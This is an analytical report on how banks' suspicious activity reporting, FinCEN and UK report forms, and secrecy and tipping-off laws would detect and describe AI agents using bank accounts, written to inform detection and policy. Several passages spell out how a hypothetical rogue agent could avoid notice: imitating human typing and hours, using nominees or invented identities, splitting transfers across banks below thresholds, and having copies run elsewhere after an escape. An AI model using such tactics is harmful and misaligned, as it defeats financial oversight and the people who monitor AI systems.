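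These clues have innocent explanations. Password managers fill in forms instantly, people with disabilities may use software to control a browser, and accounting programs often run at night. An AI assistant on the customer's own laptop uses the customer's usual device and internet connection. An agent can also easily type slowly and stop work at 11 p.m. to avoid notice.

The evidence may also reach the wrong department. According to the FFIEC manual, automated surveillance systems can take deposits, withdrawals and transfers directly from the bank's core processing system. The security or fraud team is more likely to have records of mouse movements. The manual says that departments investigating unusual activity must communicate with each other. If they don't, the security team may find a bot that has done nothing suspicious with money, while the anti-money-laundering team clears a slightly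 odd payment without knowing about the bot.

The clues also don't show whether the software is working for the account holder or for a thief. Banks ran into this problem in 2026.

### What banks found in October 2026

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 22 October that major US banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, though most banks require humans to log in themselves. But some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Many banks generally could not tell whether an agent was doing what the customer wanted. One executive said their bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to determine whether an agent had the customer's authorisation or had, in Mills' words, "gone rogue and gained access to a customer account".

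The story depends largely on unnamed sources and gives no number of accounts, sums of money or details of any particular incident. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks racing to contain the risk, but that does not mean each had found an agent misbehaving.

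Morgan Stanley told Mills that it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but sources told Mills that the bank had begun blocking third-party agents. Both can be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution, and a customer's authorised assistant isn't rogue by most definitions. However, the denial's reliability depends on how well the bank can recognise a rogue agent, and at least one industry executive admitted to struggling with that.

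The story doesn't show whether any bank filed a SAR. Under the legal test, most of the cases probably didn't require one, because sharing a password doesn't make the payments suspicious. The bank may treat a payment the agent made against the customer's wishes as a dispute or a mistake, but it has to consider a crime if someone stole the login. Asking the customer is often the quickest way to tell these cases apart. That wouldn't work if an agent had opened its own account under an invented name, because the agent would answer the bank's questions.

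Other banks were restricting agents too. On JPMorgan's earnings call on 13 October, chief executive Jamie Dimon said, "You don't want rogue agents," and chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum said the bank blocked some services that share customers' credentials and let agents move money. The executives warned that customers could be liable for what an agent did with their login. The bank said it was working on a safer way to give agents access. Mills reported that Bank of America and Citi were also restricting agents, and that most banks were allowing or moving towards read-only access, in which an agent can see an account but can't pay anyone.

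Blocking agents should prevent some harm, but it could leave less evidence in SARs. The duty to report covers transactions that someone makes or attempts, and the FFIEC manual's list of transactions covers activities such as deposits, withdrawals and transfers, but not logins. If a bank stops an agent at the login page, it may have a record in a security log but nothing to refer to the staff who file SARs. Blocking also gives agents, or the people who use them, a reason to imitate humans more carefully.

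### An agent earning small sums honestly

An AI agent that translates documents through a freelance marketplace might use a willing nominee's account, receive $900 a week, and spend most of it on servers and access to an AI model. Its income would pass the $5,000 threshold for a SAR within six weeks. But the bank would have little reason to suspect anything, because the money would come from a well-known marketplace and go to well-known technology companies, as it does for many human freelancers.

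An adaptive monitoring system might flag the account because its holder never seems to buy food or pay rent. But many people keep a separate account for a side business, so an analyst would probably close the alert. This account would most likely never trigger an alert, and even if it did, the bank would be unlikely to file a report.

The bank would be applying the test correctly, since paying for a server with money earned from translation has an obvious lawful purpose. But this means SARs can miss a patient rogue agent that avoids crime, which may be one of the more worrying kinds. Such an agent is most likely to attract attention if its business grows. A jump from $900 to $30,000 a week would differ sharply from the account's history, and the bank might question the nominee, who would know nothing about the business.

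### An agent splitting and forwarding money

Of the three accounts described here, the designer's is the most likely to trigger an alert, because software forwards all the money from a new sender to eleven new recipients within minutes. If the designer can't explain the transfers, the bank will probably file a report.

Structuring would be the wrong legal label for this, because an agent sending electronic transfers has no cash report to avoid. It might instead be avoiding the rule that banks must keep records of funds transfers of $3,000 or more, since each of the eleven payments is well below that. If the bank suspected that the money was split for this reason, it would have grounds to report. A simpler ground would be that the transfers had no apparent lawful purpose and were out of character for the customer.

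A careful agent could make itself much harder to catch by spreading the $8,000 over ten banks, so that each handled $800, well under the $5,000 minimum. It could also make rapid transfers from the day an account opened, so that they became the account's normal pattern. For much the same reason, the FFIEC manual warns against relying only on an account's history and advises banks to consider what is normal for similar accounts.

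That comparison may become less useful as legitimate agents spread. If thousands of small businesses let agents pay their suppliers in quick bursts, an adaptive system will come to treat quick bursts as normal. The bank could raise its threshold and miss more laundering, or keep it and give its analysts even more false alarms to clear.

### An agent using a stolen identity

An agent that opens an account under a stolen identity can be caught before it moves any money, because the application itself is fraudulent. The bank may notice that the documents don't match, the victim may get a letter about an account they never opened, or another bank may warn the first. In June 2026, FinCEN clarified that banks may share information about suspected fraud with one another, including attempted fraud, even if they haven't identified any proceeds, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in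 Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026).

Once the bank discovers the fraud, it will very probably file a report. Its legal duty to do so is slightly less clear if the agent has been earning its money honestly, because the funds aren't the proceeds of crime in the usual sense, and the supervisors' threshold for reporting a crime without a suspect is $25,000. But the bank would struggle to find a reasonable explanation for a customer using someone else's name, and it can always report voluntarily. Because the person named on the account is a victim, the bank may take up to 60 days to look for a suspect, and it might never find one.

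If the bank doesn't discover the fraud, the stolen identity may not affect monitoring. The agent could receive $900 a week and attract no more attention than the translator with the nominee. An invented identity is even safer for the agent because no victim can complain.

### Guidance to file less

Regulators have been encouraging banks to produce fewer routine reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies published FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). It didn't change the law, but it corrected three widespread beliefs about what the law requires:

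- Cash transactions near $10,000 don't require a SAR unless the bank has some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the cash report.
- After filing a SAR, a bank doesn't have to conduct a separate review to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. It can rely on its normal monitoring.
- A bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file. If it chooses to, a short statement will usually do.

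Banks had been doing more than this to protect themselves. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), banks often reported restaurants and small businesses that had ordinary reasons for making several cash deposits. Enforcement lawyers sometimes second-guessed decisions not to file, so banks wrote long justifications when they didn't file. John Hurley, the Treasury official in charge of financial intelligence, said SARs should provide useful information rather than "overwhelming the system with noise". FinCEN (2025) quoted him as wanting to focus compliance resources on the most significant threats.

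The advice on cash should have almost no effect on AI agents. It may even help by freeing some of the time analysts spend on structuring, which accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks in the 2017 survey that recorded alerts by type. The advice on continuing activity matters more. Under the earlier practice, a bank would typically review an account for 90 days after its first report and file again by day 150 if the activity had continued. A series of reports could show that an agent's account was growing or that the agent was changing its methods. A bank can now rely on its monitoring system instead of this review, and the system might not flag the account again.

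The advice on documentation could hinder later searches the most. Suppose that in 2028 investigators learn to recognise a certain pattern of payments as the work of a rogue agent. They might want to know which banks had noticed the pattern earlier and dismissed it. A short note such as "customer is a freelancer, activity consistent" wouldn't help them much, and a bank might not have written one at all.

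### The proposed programme rule

Banks and other reporting firms must have an anti-money-laundering programme, which includes internal controls, staff training, a compliance officer and independent testing. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, still not final, that would give firms more freedom to move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk customers and activities. Once a bank had properly established its programme, supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious failures to carry it out. Gibson Dunn describes these as "significant or systemic" failures and reports that regulators would not second-guess a firm's reasonable decisions about where to put its resources.

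The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking agencies in April but proposed matching rules in July. The changes were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster. FinCEN has suggested a 12-month wait after the final rule, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The new regime is therefore unlikely to apply before late 2027.

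Banks will still have reasons to take monitoring seriously. FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million in March 2026, alleging among other things that it had failed to detect and report suspicious activity in time. It fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August. In April, the OCC ordered Community Federal Savings Bank to have a consultant review its past monitoring and decide whether it should have filed more SARs. The OCC said the bank had expanded its payment processing business without adequate controls. A review like that could reveal an agent's transactions long after the bank first ignored them, but only if the reviewers recognized that an agent had made them.

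### Whether fewer reports would hide something new

The argument for filing fewer reports is that the useful ones would be easier to find. Firms now file about three-quarters more SARs a year than in 2019, and no one can read that many closely. If analysts spent less time on restaurants' cash deposits, they might have time to investigate why an account is active around the clock. The proposed rule might also encourage better monitoring. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) says FinCEN would have to consider a bank's effective use of AI when deciding on enforcement. Good AI monitoring could detect combinations of small oddities that no one had thought to write a detection rule for.

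No one yet knows which reports about AI agents will prove useful. A bank that concentrates on higher-risk activity must decide in advance what counts as higher risk, and it will base much of that decision on crimes it already understands. An account with a verified owner, a small balance and regular payments to a cloud provider is an obvious candidate for less monitoring. The official priorities don't help, because they predate today's AI agents. In its April proposal, FinCEN (2026) still cites the national priorities it issued in June 2021, although the law requires an update at least every four years.

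Filing fewer reports will probably make a new kind of activity slightly harder to detect, unless regulators tell banks to look for it. The October 2025 guidance alone should reduce detection little, since most of the reports it discourages are about cash. The programme rule could reduce it more if banks use their freedom to stop watching low-risk accounts closely. But the old system wasn't very good at this either, and an agent that acted slowly and had legitimate income would probably have gone undetected.

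A FinCEN alert about agent-run accounts could matter more than the number of reports, because it could prompt banks to add signs of automation to their monitoring rules without a new law. The American Bankers Association has asked for up-to-date information on law enforcement's priorities so that banks can adjust their monitoring. It also wants banks to be able to flag their highest-priority SARs so that law enforcement can check whether the banks have found a real threat. Such a flag would suit an analyst who finds an account that makes no sense but can't say what crime it involves.

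## How the report form describes an AI agent

A bank reports a suspicious account on FinCEN's electronic form. Part I identifies the subject, the person or company under suspicion. Part II covers the suspicious activity, and Parts III and IV cover the financial institutions involved. Part V is the narrative, where the filer explains in free text what looked wrong. The filing instructions that FinCEN (2026) released in April include no box or field for AI, so a filer who suspects an AI agent can say so only in a text field.

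### The subject

Every subject on the form is either an individual or an entity. An individual has a first and last name, a date of birth and a tax number, and an entity has a legal name from its articles of incorporation or a similar document. An AI agent has none of these, so the filer will normally name the account holder. In the earlier example, the subject would be the designer whose account forwarded $8,000 to eleven strangers.

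If a bank suspects both a known customer and someone it can't identify, FinCEN wants a subject record for the customer only, with a description of the other party in the narrative. A program working alongside a named customer therefore never gets its own subject record.

FinCEN doesn't let filers list victims as subjects. If the bank knows an identity is stolen but has no suspect, the filer ticks a box for unavailable information and leaves the name and address blank, but can still enter the account number. If the bank doesn't realize an identity is invented, that identity would probably appear as an ordinary subject, with a date of birth.

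Part I also lists the relationships a subject might have with the bank. One option is "Agent", but it appears alongside accountants, appraisers and attorneys, and presumably means someone who acts for the bank. A filer who ticked it for an AI program would be describing the program as the bank's representative.

"Other", which comes with a text box, would be a better choice. But FinCEN bans certain words and phrases, including "unknown", "customer" and "computer generated", from every text field except the narrative. The agency presumably wanted to keep out filler, but the ban also rules out some natural ways to describe a program using a customer's account.

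### The activity boxes

Part II lists 77 kinds of suspicious activity in ten categories, and the filer must tick at least one box. In the designer's case, the filer might tick the boxes for suspicious electronic transfers, a transaction out of pattern for the customer, and a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose. Other boxes cover identity theft, account takeover and "straw-man" transactors, the last of which would include a nominee. All of these could be accurate for an agent-run account, but they would be just as accurate if a human had made the transfers.

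Each category also has an "Other" box with a text field. One bank might write "suspected AI agent" there, another might write "bot activity" or "unauthorised software", and a third might leave it blank because the standard boxes already fit.

The form's field for when the activity happened takes dates but not times, so the six minutes in which the designer's money left would appear only in the narrative or in an attached spreadsheet of transactions. The lists of products and payment instruments don't include cryptocurrency, so a filer has to write that in too.

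### Cyber events and IP addresses

FinCEN added optional fields for cyber events. Filers can say whether an attack targeted the institution or its customers, and enter up to 99 technical indicators, such as malware signatures, suspicious email addresses and the hardware identifiers of devices. These fields would suit an agent that broke into an account, but not an assistant that logs in with a password its owner gave it, because no attack has taken place.

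A separate field for IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, is more promising. It covers any online contact between the subject and the institution, including an ordinary login, and records the date and time to the second. FinCEN also tells filers to explain the address in the narrative. If an agent logged in from a data centre, this field could record that in a form investigators can search. But the form has no dedicated field for typing speed, pointer movements or access tokens, which can be better evidence of software.

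The filer also has to get the information from the bank's technical staff. FinCEN encourages compliance teams to involve them, but in one of its examples the IT department is too busy restoring operations to look for more details. The bank reports what it has, which FinCEN calls acceptable.

These fields exist because filers had already described many cyber events in narratives, and FinCEN wanted to retrieve that information quickly. AI agents might get their own fields the same way, but filers would first have to notice them and describe them in many reports.

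### Field 2 and key terms

Field 2, near the top of the form, gives the filer 50 characters for a note to FinCEN. Filers mainly use it for key terms. FinCEN often includes one of these codes when it publishes a warning about a crime, and asks filers to copy it into field 2 and the narrative. Anyone with access to the database can then find reports on that subject even if the banks described it differently.

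FinCEN (2024) asked banks to use the code "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" for reports about deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate real people or documents. A bank could make up its own code, but nobody would know to search for it. FinCEN tells filers to leave field 2 blank if the report doesn't relate to an advisory, a geographic order or "other targeted activity". A filer could still write "SUSPECTED AUTONOMOUS AI AGENT" there, which fits within the field's 50-character limit.

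The public list of key terms, which FinCEN (2026) last updated in July, has no term for AI agents. Judging by their titles, the 16 entries later than the deepfake alert concern threats such as cartels, Iranian sanctions evasion, sextortion, crypto kiosks and human trafficking at the World Cup, and none is about AI.

The most recent entry shows how a report can name a crime without recording the AI involved. In July, FinCEN (2026) warned about "ghost students", stolen identities that fraud rings enrol at colleges to collect federal student aid. The rings may use AI to forge documents. They may also have chatbots do the coursework, because a student must stay enrolled for 60% of the term to receive a full refund. A chatbot that impersonates a student for weeks so that someone can collect money is close to what this search is meant to find. But FinCEN asks for the key term "FIN-2026-FSAFRAUD"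 and the text "Federal Student Aid Fraud" in the "Other" box, so a bank could follow both instructions exactly without mentioning a chatbot.

That choice made sense because FinCEN was looking for student-aid fraud. Newsroom America reported that by October FinCEN had identified about $270 million in suspicious activity potentially linked to such fraud and referred its findings to federal investigators. Appel (2026), in *Bank reports help FinCEN identify $270M in possible student aid schemes*, credited reports from banks and other financial institutions with helping. It isn't clear how much the key term contributed.

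FinCEN issued at least three more alerts and a notice in October. The first alert was about the A7 network, a Russia-linked payment operation, and the second was about Iranian abuse of religious charities, as Newsroom America's *FinCEN Alerts Banks to Iranian Regime Abuse of Religious Charity Networks* (2026) reported. At the end of the month, FinCEN issued a notice on the misuse of charities and an alert about "foreign agents", meaning people or companies rather than AI agents.

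### What "agent" already means

That last alert concerns a pattern in which a foreign agent instructs a US money services business to pay a separate company abroad, which the agent presents as a supplier or partner. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* gives the alert's key term as "FIN2026FOREIGNAGENT". Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures* (2026) gives its full title as "Alert on Risks Associated with Foreign-Agent-Directed Transactions". A reader who knew about AI but not money transmission could easily think "agent" here meant an AI agent.

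In Part III of the SAR form, an agent is an independent business that handles transactions for a financial institution, such as a supermarket that sells money orders. The word has had this meaning for a long time. Earlier FinCEN guidance covered how money services businesses should manage the risks of their "foreign agents", and the A7 alert came with a proposed rule on the network's "Sub-Agents", as Newsroom America reported. Narratives may also mention insurance agents, estate agents and federal agents. The technical details of a login don't help to identify AI agents either, because the text that a web browser sends to identify itself is called a "user agent".

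A search for "agent" would therefore return many reports unrelated to AI. Searching for "AI agent" would be more precise but would miss reports in which the filer wrote "bot", "script", "automated session" or "ChatGPT". An investigator could search for all of these, but "automated" would also return reports that mention automated payroll systems or the Automated Clearing House. Better software could reduce this problem, but by how much depends on the search tools and who is allowed to use them.

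### British glossary codes

The UK's financial intelligence unit (UKFIU), part of the National Crime Agency (NCA), uses glossary codes as its equivalent of key terms. Each code marks a report as relating to a particular threat. Under the NCA's *Submitting a SAR* (2025), reporters should normally pick codes from a list in the agency's online portal and shouldn't type them. This avoids misspellings but gives reporters even less room to improvise than field 2 does. The NCA accepts that there may be no relevant code. It also issues alerts with their own codes, which go in another field.

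The agency can add codes quickly. In March 2022, within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it introduced XXSNEXX for suspected money laundering linked to sanctioned entities (UKFIU, 2022). Comsure's *December 2025 Important updates to UK SARs guidance* (2026) shows that new guidance replaced all the earlier documents in December 2025, so the 2022 lists are out of date. The current list is in the portal, so an outsider can't readily check whether it has a code for AI agents.

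The British form has the same basic limitation as the American one, since its main party must be a person or a legal entity. It has a dedicated field for a crypto wallet address, but it has one for IP addresses only if the main party is a legal entity. For an individual, IP addresses would have to go under "any other information". The reason for suspicion can run to 8,000 characters, about three pages, which is plenty of room to describe an agent.

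The UK's National Crime Agency warns that reports may not appear in relevant searches if reporters put details only in the form's free-text field. Reports that mention an AI agent are likely to have this problem, because the form has no more suitable field for that detail. British reporters must also identify suspected criminal or terrorist property, so an account that merely behaves like software may not justify a report.

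### One account described in two ways

FinCEN wants the narrative to explain what was unusual, who benefited and whether anyone offered an explanation. Its checklist has no question about how the transactions were entered or whether software might have made them. A filer can therefore write a perfectly good narrative without considering the possibility. Here is an invented one for the designer's account:

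> The subject is a self-employed graphic designer who has banked with us since 2024. On October 19, 2026, she received $8,000 from a company that had never paid her before. That evening the full amount left her account in eleven transfers to new recipients. She said she did not recognize the recipients and could not explain the payments. We found no business purpose for the transfers and suspect money laundering.

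A second employee, who has looked at the login records, might add this:

> The transfers went out 31 to 33 seconds apart. The login came from a cloud hosting company's IP address, and we recorded no pointer movement. The subject said that in August she gave an AI assistant her password so it could pay invoices, but that she never told it to make these payments. We do not know whether the assistant or someone else sent them.

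Both versions are accurate and would satisfy the legal duty to report. The difference matters years later, when someone looks for accounts that AI agents may have used. The table assumes that only the second filer filled in the IP address field.

| Search | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's name | Found | Found |
| The box for transactions out of pattern | Found, among many others | Found, among many others |
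| "AI agent" | Missed | Missed |
| "bot" or "automated" | Missed | Missed |
| "AI assistant" | Missed | Found |
| The hosting company's IP address | Missed | Found, if the searcher already has the address |

The most obvious search would miss even the careful version, because the designer called the program an assistant and the bank used her word. A key term would fix that. It wouldn't directly help with the first version, since that filer didn't know about the software, but the alert that introduced the term could tell banks to check for such software.

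### Narratives drafted by AI

Software may increasingly write these narratives. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi et al., 2025) describes a system that drafts SAR narratives for human investigators to edit. It first extracts warning signs from transactions, identity records and other documents. Machine-learning models then estimate which known types of crime the case resembles, such as elder exploitation or a romance scam. Specialised programs examine details such as location and payment speed, and a language model writes the draft. Another program checks the draft against the specialised programs' findings, the reporting rules and previously approved narratives.

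In principle, this drafting software could record signs of automation more reliably than people do. It can calculate the intervals between eleven transfers every time, which a person at the end of a long shift might not do. Its components for unusual payment speed and for compromised accounts might both pick up an agent. If many banks used the same software, it might also describe automation in the same words each time, which would make text searches much more useful.

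The design could also lead the system to miss an AI agent's role. According to the paper, the extraction step "abstracts away low-level details" and flags broad categories such as atypical payment behaviour. A 32-second interval is a low-level detail, so this step could remove it. The next step compares the case with known crimes, but the paper's list doesn't include an AI agent acting without its owner's permission. The system might well label the designer's case as an account takeover, and the final check could reinforce that label because earlier narratives described similar transfers that way.

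The paper's evaluation doesn't settle which effect would be stronger. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts, giving narrative completeness an average of 3.52 out of 5 and efficiency gains 3.06. The paper converts these ratings to 70% and 61%, and describes the second as a time saving of around 61%, although nobody timed the work. The evaluation also didn't test whether unusual details in the raw records appeared in the finished drafts.

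Naik and colleagues also gave case data directly to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. On complex cases, the models invented interactions and transactions. Today's models are much better, so this result is probably out of date. But a stronger model won't necessarily solve the other problem, because it can't mention an interval that an earlier step has removed.

A bank could test this fairly easily by running both versions of the designer's case through its drafting software and checking whether the intervals and the data-centre login appear in the final text. If they don't, the bank could add an instruction to report signs of automation, which would apply to every later draft. Retraining thousands of analysts would take much longer. Without such an instruction, the software seems more likely to smooth out these details, since its designers and the investigators who grade its drafts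 all want narratives that resemble good existing ones.

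## What the secrecy rules forbid and what they allow

Suppose the bank files the fuller report on the designer's account, with the 32-second intervals and the login from a data centre. FinCEN will receive it, but two companies could act on those facts sooner. The company behind the AI assistant could look for a fault in the assistant, and the hosting company could find the server. American law forbids mentioning the report, but it gives the bank much more freedom to discuss what happened in the account. A cautious bank employee might wrongly think the law forbids telling either company anything.

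### The American rule

Under section 5318(g)(2) of title 31 of the U.S. Code (2020), a financial institution that has reported a transaction may not "notify any person involved in the transaction that the transaction has been ..." or disclose information that would reveal the report. The same rule applies to its current or former staff and contractors.

The regulation for banks, in the eCFR, forbids disclosing a SAR to anyone, including people with no connection to the transaction. However, a bank may show a SAR to FinCEN, to law enforcement at any level, and to the regulators that examine it for compliance with the BSA. It may also share one within its own corporate group for some purposes. If anyone else demands a SAR, even with a subpoena, the bank must refuse and tell FinCEN about the request. Money services businesses have the same duty of secrecy.

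FinCEN set the current wording in *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010). It explained that a bank must also keep quiet about *not* having filed a report, because otherwise a refusal to answer would reveal that it had filed one. In FinCEN's example, a bank has filed a SAR on company A but not on B or C, and someone suing the bank asks for records on all three. If the bank hands over the records for B and C but refuses to discuss A, it may have revealed the SAR.

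Government officials have the same obligation, as FinCEN (2010) reminded them in a separate advisory. They may disclose a SAR only when their official duties require it, for example in response to a grand jury or a congressional committee. Those duties don't include giving one to a journalist or a private litigant.

The penalties apply to individuals as well as firms. FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) lists a maximum criminal penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The maximum civil penalty was then $100,000 per violation. The eCFR now lists inflation-adjusted penalties of $71,545 to $286,184 for wilful violations of the BSA. Those amounts date from January 2025 and still apply because a government shutdown left officials without the price data for a 2026 adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation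 adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*.

In practice the fines can be much smaller. FinCEN fined a bank employee $25,000 in 2011 for telling the subject of a SAR about the report, according to Gunster's *FinCEN assesses civil money penalty for suspicious activity report disclosure*. That is still a lot of money for most bank employees, and they would gain nothing personally by warning an AI company.

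### The report and the facts behind it

SAR secrecy doesn't cover the events that led to the report. FinCEN wrote that firms may disclose the underlying facts, transactions and documents "for any purpose", as long as they don't reveal a SAR or notify anyone involved that one exists. When asked whether a bank could show its SARs to a potential buyer of the bank, FinCEN objected but said the bank could provide statistics and underlying information.

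FinCEN relied on two court decisions to distinguish what banks must keep secret from what they can disclose. In *Cotton v. Private Bank and Trust* (2002), a federal court in Illinois held that a bank must produce the ordinary business records that raised its suspicions, but not draft SARs or other work on the report. In *Whitney National Bank v. Karam* (2004), a federal court in Texas extended the protection to discussions before and after a filing, and to discussions of suspected violations that never led to a filing.

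A business record may make it obvious to an expert that the bank probably filed a SAR. FinCEN accepts this, and gives a copy of a fraudulent cheque as an example of a record that a bank may disclose anyway. For the designer's account, the line would fall roughly like this:

| Item in the bank's files | Covered by SAR secrecy? |
|---|---|
| Statement showing the $8,000 and the eleven transfers | No |
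| Login record with the time and IP address | No |
| Security team's note that software was controlling the session | Probably not, if the team writes such notes routinely |
| Alert from the anti-money-laundering monitoring system | Unclear, so a cautious bank would keep it secret |
| Analyst's memo on whether to file | Yes, even if the bank didn't file |
| Draft or final SAR | Yes |

The best evidence that software used the account is therefore among the easiest to share. The security team usually collects it, whether or not anyone is considering a SAR. Warning outsiders is legally safer because that team is separate from the anti-money-laundering staff.

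A bank could still break the rule by contacting an AI developer only when it files a SAR about the developer's agents, because the developer could then infer a SAR from each contact. The bank could avoid this by warning developers whenever it has certain technical evidence, including in cases it has decided not to report.

### What privacy law adds

FinCEN's permission covers only SAR secrecy, and other laws protect customers' information. The main federal one is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which generally stops a bank from giving an individual's private financial information to an unrelated company unless the bank has told the customer and offered a chance to opt out. The exceptions include disclosures made with the customer's consent or to prevent fraud or unauthorised transactions.

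The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act protects people who use a bank for personal or household purposes. It doesn't protect companies, so it would offer little protection for a business account that an agent opened through Meow, although the bank's contract or state law might. An account under a stolen name needs more care, because the file contains a real victim's details. An invented customer has no privacy to protect, but the bank may not know that the customer is invented.

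### The account holder

The designer is the easiest person to tell. The bank can discuss her own transactions with her, say that software seems to have made them and advise her to change her password. It has good reason to, since she may dispute the payments and the assistant may make more. If she asks whether the bank has filed a SAR, it can't confirm or deny it, because she is a person involved in the transaction even if she is an innocent victim. American secrecy law therefore does little to stop banks from telling customers about the activity of delegated agents.

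The bank should probably phone her, though. An assistant that can read her email would see a written warning, perhaps before she did.

If a rogue agent opened the account under an invented name, the contact details lead back to the agent. The bank may legally ask the agent to explain a payment, but the question alone would alert it. If the account is in a nominee's name, the bank would be asking a real person, who might pass the question on to whoever was paying them.

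### The AI developer

An AI developer that had the exact times of the eleven transfers could search its own records for a model that was active on the bank's website then, which neither the bank nor FinCEN can do. The developer might identify the responsible user, or find that the model was running without any identifiable user.

The secrecy rules would let the bank provide those times, the IP address and anything the agent had typed into the payment forms, but the bank couldn't say that it had filed a SAR. If the SAR covered a payment from the account to the developer for access to a model, the developer would be a person involved in the transaction. The statute's most explicit ban is on telling such a person about the report, but the bank could still give the developer the facts.

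Privacy law limits what the bank can say about an individual customer. The designer would probably permit the disclosure. Without permission, the bank could rely on the fraud exception if it suspected theft or a false identity. That exception fits less well if the account holder is genuine and the agent's activity is unusual but legitimate.

The larger obstacles are practical. A bank can often tell that software is using an account without knowing which company's model is behind it. Once the bank has blocked the agent, it has mostly solved its own problem, and a mistaken accusation could lead to a lawsuit. The U.S. Code protects banks from being sued for telling a government agency about a possible violation of law, but it doesn't clearly protect a tip to a private company. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks share suspicions with one another with legal protection, but AI developers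 can't take part.

OpenAI's agents read secrets stored in the company's own systems, so a warning emailed to a developer might also end up where the suspected model could read it. This risk didn't exist when Congress wrote these rules.

### The cloud provider

A bank that traced the login to a rented server could send the hosting company the IP address and the time of the login, and say that the machine had used a bank account under a false name. The bank wouldn't need to mention a SAR or identify the customer, so neither the secrecy rules nor privacy law should be much of an obstacle. Banks already send hosting companies similar complaints about phishing sites.

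A complaint to the hosting company may be the most useful warning a bank could give about a rogue agent on rented servers, because the company can turn off the machine. The main drawback is that a copy of the agent running elsewhere could notice the shutdown, and investigators following the agent's money could then lose the trail. A bank that knew of an investigation would want to check with the police first, while one that didn't might have little reason to complain after blocking the login.

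### A government AI safety institute

The US counterpart to the UK's AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that works on testing AI models. A bank can't give it a SAR because it is neither a law enforcement agency nor a regulator that examines banks under the BSA.

FinCEN might be able to share SAR information with the centre. In its 2010 rule, FinCEN told state agencies outside the permitted list to request SAR information from it rather than from banks. It also wrote that sharing a SAR with another government agency wouldn't necessarily fall outside an employee's official duties. The centre would first need some reason to ask, and would presumably have to explain how its request served the purposes of the BSA.

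The bank can still give the centre the underlying facts, within limits. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricts what banks may give federal agencies about individuals and small partnerships. But it lets a bank tell an agency that it has information about a possible violation of law, identify the account and describe the suspected activity. Together with the protection against lawsuits, this makes it safer for a bank to report a suspected crime to the government than to call the developer. Neither provision would fit a strange but apparently lawful account well.

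No law requires a bank to contact the centre, and a compliance officer who has just filed a SAR will probably feel that the bank has already told the government. But the SAR goes to a part of the government that doesn't specialise in AI.

### A journalist

A bank can't tell a journalist whether it has filed a SAR. Privacy law has no general exception for the press, so the bank normally can't share an individual's account records either. It can talk about what it is seeing overall. FinCEN distinguishes "statistical or abstract information" and general discussion from disclosures that could alert the person involved.

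The executives who told Axios in October 2026 about unauthorised agents in customers' accounts seem to have stayed within this limit, since the story named no customers and mentioned no SARs. The story would have read the same whether the banks had filed hundreds of SARs or none. Even this much disclosure is unusual, because a bank gains little by saying publicly that it can't tell who is using its accounts.

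### British, European and Australian rules

Tipping-off laws differ mainly in whether a disclosure must threaten an investigation to be illegal. The European rule in the table is Article 73 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027. Until then, member states use national laws based on an earlier directive with a similar ban.

| Jurisdiction | What a bank may not reveal | Harm to an investigation required? | Longest prison term |
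|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A SAR, or whether one exists | No | Five years |
| United Kingdom | That it has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered | Yes, the disclosure must be likely to prejudice one | Two years |
| European Union, from July 2027 | That it is assessing activity for a possible report, has reported or will report, or that an analysis is or may be under way | No | Depends on national law |
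| Australia | Information about a suspicious matter report, its name for a SAR | Yes, prejudice must be at least reasonably foreseeable | Two years |

The British offence, in section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, can be committed by telling anyone, not just the customer. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* describes it as telling "a person" about a report or investigation when the disclosure is likely to cause prejudice and the person making it knows or suspects this. A British bank could therefore tell an AI developer that it had filed a report if it had no reason to think this would prejudice an investigation, but an American bank could not tell the developer even then.

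The Court of Appeal first considered the offence in 2026, in *R v Osmond*. According to Mishcon de Reya's *R v Osmond [2026]* (2026), William Osmond was a solicitor whose client had lent £4 million towards an £8 million house. On 7 June 2018, an investigator from the Serious Fraud Office phoned Osmond about the loan. Osmond called the client the next day, and the following week he flew to Malta, where the client lived. He later gave the investigator a forged letter, backdated by five years. A jury convicted him of tipping off and forgery, and he received a nine-month suspended sentence.

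Osmond argued that the wider investigation was already public and that he had learned of it from the Serious Fraud Office itself. The court rejected both arguments and refused him leave to appeal. Disclosing a less publicised strand of a famous investigation can still be tipping off, regardless of who told the professional about it. Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence* says the decision confirms the offence's broad reach.

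After an AI escape, the public may know that a company's agents have broken out, while only one bank and a few investigators know that one of them has an account. The bank couldn't assume that news coverage of the escape made it safe to discuss the account. Mishcon de Reya advises professionals to assume that telling a client about any investigation carries a risk. If banks were as cautious with developers and hosting companies, the British harm test would make little difference in practice.

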